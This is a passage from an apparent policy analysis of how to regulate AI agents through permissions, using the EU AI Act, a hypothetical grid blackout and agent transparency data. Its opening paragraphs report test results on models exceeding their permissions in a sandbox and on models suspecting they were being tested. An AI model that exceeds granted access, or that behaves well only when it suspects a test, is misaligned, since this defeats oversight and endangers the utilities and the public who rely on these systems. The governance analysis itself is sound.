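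These figures are evidence against the earlier worry that a list of permissions becomes less reliable as models get stronger, which would force the law to return to capability as its trigger. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test the company reports, and Mythos 5.1 had matched or beaten Mythos 5. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Skill rose while the rate fell by more than 90%. The change was apparently in the models' propensity, the third factor in Sharkey and colleagues' framework, which neither a capability test nor a list of permissions measures. The results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the two smallest models they tested were the worst offenders.

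The improvement strengthens the case for permissions, but less than one might conclude from the percentages. If an agent faced such an opening in every task and had a 3.1 per cent chance of taking it each time, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of taking at least one within 22 tasks and a 96 per cent chance within 100. Real tasks will seldom offer such an easy opening. But a utility's agent may run thousands of tasks a week, so it still needs a barrier even if the rate is low.

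The models also may not behave as well outside tests. Pogorelec reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could score 3.1 per cent and still be no safer than its predecessor in a power station. The trend is also based on only three figures, all from one company's test of its own models, and the next model could reverse it.

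The weakened sandbox also limits what the figures can prove. They measure how often a model uses an existing opening, but give little indication of how often it could create one in a barrier designed to contain it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that nobody issued. The July incidents show that a sufficiently skilled agent may still get in some other way.

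A permissions rule therefore has to consider, besides the list of permissions, how often the model exceeds its permissions when it has the chance and whether it is skilled enough to get past the barrier that enforces them. Both can change between versions. If the utility had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 in November, the agent's permissions would have stayed the same, but the list would have become better evidence of what the agent would do. A later replacement could make the list worse evidence again, so a licence based on permissions should lapse, or at least require a new test, when the model changes.

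## Who would hold the duty, and who could check it?

Someone has to hold that licence, notice when the model changes and arrange the new test. Under a capability rule, these duties would fall on the few companies that train advanced models. Under a permissions rule, they could fall on anyone who connects an agent to something. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 model providers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62 per cent, or more than 1,200, were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025. Consultancies have an interest in reporting high adoption, but a regulator would struggle to inspect even a tenth of that number.

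The EU's AI Act is a useful test of how to divide responsibility because it sets separate duties for the maker of a model, the maker of a finished system and the organisation that uses the system.

### When an agent falls under the AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an "AI system". The Act defines such a system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The utility's agent in deployment (c) clearly meets this definition because a command to a breaker is an output that influences a physical environment.

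Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

The Act imposes few duties for an agent that counts as an AI system but is not high-risk. Its makers must avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. The requirements for high-risk systems are more demanding and were due to start on the same day, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The requirements will now apply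 from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products covered by EU safety laws.

Critical infrastructure is one of the Act's eight high-risk areas, and it includes AI intended as a safety component in running the electricity supply. The utility's agent would probably count as high-risk if it controls breakers, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply for another year. The Act doesn't cover the targeting agent in deployment (d), because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

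### A purpose for something that has many

Whether a system falls in one of the eight areas depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions, contracts and marketing. This works for a program that only scores loan applicants. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on how agents outpace the law, objects that the concept is too static for agents, which find unprogrammed routes to a goal. But an agent can find a new route without changing its purpose, as when a utility's agent discovers a better way to balance the load. The more serious difficulty is that the provider of a general-purpose agent does not know what its customers will use it for.

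As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) would address this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, an agent would still count as high-risk if its vendor's terms of service forbade use in power stations but the instructions explained how to connect it to a control room.

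The draft would also close two gaps in the earlier sample rule on permissions. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement would not affect a system's class, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The agent would therefore stay in the high-risk class even if an engineer approved 200 of its changes a day. According to a commentary by Enzai, the draft treats several agents that work together towards a high-risk decision as one system, so a company could not avoid the high-risk class by dividing the task among them.

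These guidelines are not yet final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even then, they will be only an interpretation of the law.

Under the reversed default, the provider of an ordinary office agent would have to exclude every high-risk use consistently, or else meet the high-risk requirements for a product that mostly drafts emails. Providers may also find it hard to tell which uses to exclude. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 expert study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40 per cent could not be conclusively classified. The Act was not yet final then, but similar doubts remain, for instance about whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job belongs to the high-risk area for education.

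Under the EU AI Act, an agent's permissions are evidence of its purpose, but a new permission changes its class only if its purpose changes too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a tool that summarises documents. If a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, the tool may become high-risk. The access makes the ranking possible, and the ranking changes the tool's purpose. Likewise, switching the utility agent's credential from read-only to write would change its class only if the agent took on a safety function as a result.

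### How the Act divides the work

Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give companies that build on them a good understanding of what the models can and cannot do. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate the model and reduce that risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it robust and design it so that people can oversee it. The system's deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

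Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, yet has the lightest duties. A system provider can leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement them.

A high-risk system must let its overseers halt it "in a safe state". Suppose the utility's agent is moving a district from one power line to another. If someone stops it after it has disconnected the old line but before it has connected the new one, the district loses power. The vendor can supply a stop button, but only the utility knows which intermediate states are safe.

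A customer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

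Together with the draft guidelines, this exception gives vendors a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. A clear and consistent exclusion would keep the vendor's product out of the high-risk class and free the vendor from having to help a customer that ignores it. A utility that connected the agent to its breakers anyway would take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the information it needed to fulfil them. This is fair to a vendor that never wanted to serve power stations, and it may push utilities towards products made for them, but it does little for safety if a utility goes ahead regardless.

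A company that builds its own agent has the same problem. *Mind The Gap* describes a deployer that downloads a model, adds the software that runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The paper argues that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses in such cases. The law can treat the company as the provider of a new system, but that status does not give the company any information about how the model was trained.

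### What the Code of Practice asks about tools

The Act's most detailed guidance on agents is for model providers. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta has refused. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive evidence.

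An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk and separates capabilities from affordances, much as Sharkey and colleagues do. The list of capabilities includes the ability to use tools and the ability to control physical systems. The list of affordances and other sources includes access to tools, computing power or "physical systems including critical infrastructure", as well as the level of human oversight, the number of users and the way the provider releases the model. A signatory must consider both lists when it identifies its model's risks.

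Under the Code, affordances count for less in deciding whether those risks are acceptable. Signatories generally have to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". They may also use other measures, such as the model's propensities or estimates of the risk. A model's access to a power grid can therefore prompt a signatory to investigate a risk without moving the model into a higher tier.

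This is a sensible choice for a code addressed to model makers, who cannot know every customer's settings. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must describe the model's affordances and explain any uncertainty about how customers will integrate it into other systems. If the signatory sells an agent built on its own model, it must also monitor the model as part of that agent after release. For agents that other companies build, the Code suggests measures such as identifiers for models and tools for monitoring incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it requires none of them.

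The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can also be decisive when it designates the model as carrying systemic risk, which brings it under these duties. This is a partial alternative to the compute threshold, but it still concerns what the model can do, not what a particular customer has allowed.

### One blackout and four companies

Suppose that four companies each supply part of deployment (c).

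| Company | Its contribution | What it cannot easily see | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The weights | The harness and the grid | Model provider |
| Agent vendor | The harness, which asks for approval only before "unusual" commands | Which commands are dangerous at this utility | System provider |
| Tool supplier | A connector that turns the agent's requests into breaker operations | Which agents use the connector, and for what | None |
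| Utility | A credential that covers every breaker in the region | How the model was trained and how the connector works inside | Deployer |

One afternoon, the tool supplier updates its connector to number breakers from one instead of zero. The agent's memory still has the old numbers, so when it sends a command to open breaker 14, the connector targets the one next to it. The harness classes the command as routine and lets it through without human approval. The credential covers both breakers, so the control system opens the wrong one, and 12,000 homes lose power.

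Any of the four could have prevented this. A more careful model might have checked the breaker's label first, and a stricter harness would have required approval. The tool supplier could have warned its customers about the new numbering, and the utility could have issued a narrower credential. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them fully knows about it or is clearly responsible for it.

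The AI Act covers this chain unevenly. The model maker's systemic-risk duties concern dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, which do not include a numbering error. The tool supplier made the change that set off the blackout, but it is neither a model provider nor a system provider. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information, and that the AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for those contracts.

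A provider must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system, but that is also difficult here because the evidence is spread across four companies. The vendor must also investigate, although the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

Two proposals would make the chain easier to trace. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Here the inventory would include the connector, so the vendor would at least know whose updates to watch. But the vendor would need the utility's help to complete it, and would have to revise it whenever the utility connected something new.

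In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Here that layer is the harness, whose logs would show what the model requested and when. But the logs might not show the mistake, because they would record that the agent had requested breaker 14 and that the connector had reported success even if a different breaker had opened. Only the utility's control system would show which breaker had opened, so an investigator would need both sets of records.

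### What an outsider can find out

Staufer and colleagues searched public information on 30 prominent agents for 45 facts about each, such as its tools, approval settings and safety tests. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the results, but only four developers replied with substantive comments. The findings describe the market on 31 December 2025.

The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17 per cent. Among the safety entries, 135 of 240 were empty, or 56 per cent. For agents that businesses use to automate their work, the figure was 66 per cent.

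| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

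A company may test its agent carefully and publish nothing, so a missing document does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Some figures will also have changed since the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. But an outsider has to work with what companies disclose, and the index probably makes the market as a whole look better than it is, because it covers well-known products from companies with reputations to protect. It leaves out agents that companies use only internally and those built for a single field, such as a specialised grid agent.

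Nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This supports capability rules, because an evaluator who understands these three families knows something about almost every agent. It does not help with permissions, because even a perfect index of products would not show which breakers a particular utility had let its agent control.

Official inspectors can see more than the public. National authorities can demand documents, enter business premises and, under certain conditions, examine source code. But the Act divides supervision between the AI Office, which covers general-purpose models and systems built by the same company as the model, and national authorities, which cover most other high-risk systems. After the blackout, the model maker would answer to the AI Office, and the vendor and the utility would answer to a national authority.

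Both levels are short of experts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks, while METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on advanced models. The AI Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, and METR pays between $200,000 and $340,000. A permissions rule would need few people who can test advanced models but far more inspectors who understand power stations, hospitals and banks.

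### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for AI agents is aimed first at the organisations that deploy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it on 22 January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the first in the world designed specifically for agents. The authority asks organisations to assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users act responsibly. On 20 May it added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

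The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from a vendor, so a utility could not excuse itself by blaming its vendor. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework can therefore help a court or customer judge whether a company was careful, but it does not provide for anyone to check beforehand.

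American standards work is at an earlier stage. CAISI's request for information on agent security collects comments and imposes no duties. In March 2026, CAISI published a study of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite. Neither document is a standard that a utility could use to verify which agent sent a command, or on whose authority.

Some of the technology for checking already exists. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each web request, which the receiving site can check against a published key. It was the only agent in the index to do so. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details, and six of the 30 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A signature proves which product sent a request, but not that the person behind the agent had authority to make it.

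### Three places to put the duty

Supporters of putting the duty on deployers argue that deployers make the decision that creates the danger. The utility issued a credential covering every breaker in the region, knew what the breakers did and could have withdrawn the credential in a minute. But most deployers know little about AI. A small water company cannot judge how often a model exceeds its permissions, and a vendor may not tell it. Supporters can reply that the law need only license deployers that connect agents to critical systems, and that these are mostly organisations that already employ safety engineers. This reply is persuasive if vendors have to share what they know. The Act's exception for vendors that exclude high-risk uses should therefore be narrower for critical systems. For example, a vendor that knowingly continues to supply a power station should have to cooperate whatever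 its terms say.

The duty could instead fall on owners of tools and infrastructure, who would have to build limits into the equipment. A grid control system could reject any command that would overload a neighbouring line, whoever sent it. These limits would work even if the agent had stolen a password or an attacker had supplied the model. No duty on vendors or honest deployers can achieve that. This approach would also cover the tool supplier, whom the AI Act leaves out.

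However, such a duty can make people responsible for risks that others create. A shop's website may receive visits from thousands of agents that the shop never invited. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its Comet browser agent, after complaining that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If the law required every website owner to distinguish agents from people, many could not comply, because few agents identify themselves. This objection is much weaker for a power grid. The utility usually both owns the grid and deploys the agent, and a limit on dangerous commands can apply equally to people and machines, so nobody has to tell them apart. The limit would not stop every accident, since the command that cut power to 12,000 homes might have been appropriate on another day.

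A third approach is to regulate the provider's default settings. Agents could come with read-only access and approval prompts switched on, so that one change by a vendor would protect thousands of customers. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, already requires approval for actions by default, although customers can also set up agents that run without it. However, customers change defaults, and seven of the 30 agents in the index had a harness that anyone could download and rewrite.

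Defaults are still worth regulating because changing one leaves evidence. If the vendor's harness had required approval before every breaker operation, the utility would have had to switch that requirement off, and a dated record would show who did so. Responsibility could pass to the utility from that moment. Without such a default, the vendor and the utility can each say they assumed the other had dealt with approvals.

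The three duties mostly complement each other, because each applies to a setting that a different party controls. The vendor would answer for the defaults, the utility for the credential and any default it changed, and the owner of the control system for the commands that system accepts. The model maker would answer for its test results and for what it told the vendor. An investigator would then know which records to request from each company, although the problem of many hands would remain.

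### Whether sector rules already do the work

Europe already has many laws of the kind Gardhouse and colleagues would apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues list data protection, cybersecurity and product liability laws that apply to agents alongside the AI Act. One is the NIS2 Directive, which requires energy companies and other important operators to manage cybersecurity risks, including access to their systems and the security of their suppliers. They must also report significant incidents. In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and places the most critical suppliers under direct European oversight.

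For the utility, such rules could achieve most of what a permissions law would. An energy regulator can ask how the utility controls access to the grid. It also has some influence over the maker of the connector, because the utility has a duty to manage its suppliers. A separate licence for the agent would duplicate much of this and might give the utility two authorities with different views of the same credential, as happened with the phase shifters. Adding a few questions about agents to existing inspections would be cheaper.

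The inspectors would still need help testing the model, since an energy regulator is unlikely to have anyone who can measure how often a model exceeds its permissions. A central body such as the AI Office could test each model once and share the results with regulators in every sector, which is a better use of scarce experts than hiring a few for each regulator.

Sector rules also miss dangers that belong to no sector. No energy or banking supervisor is responsible for a chat assistant that helps a novice make a nerve agent, or for a research agent inside an AI laboratory. In both cases the developer is the only company that can act before the harm occurs, so the developer has to hold the duty.
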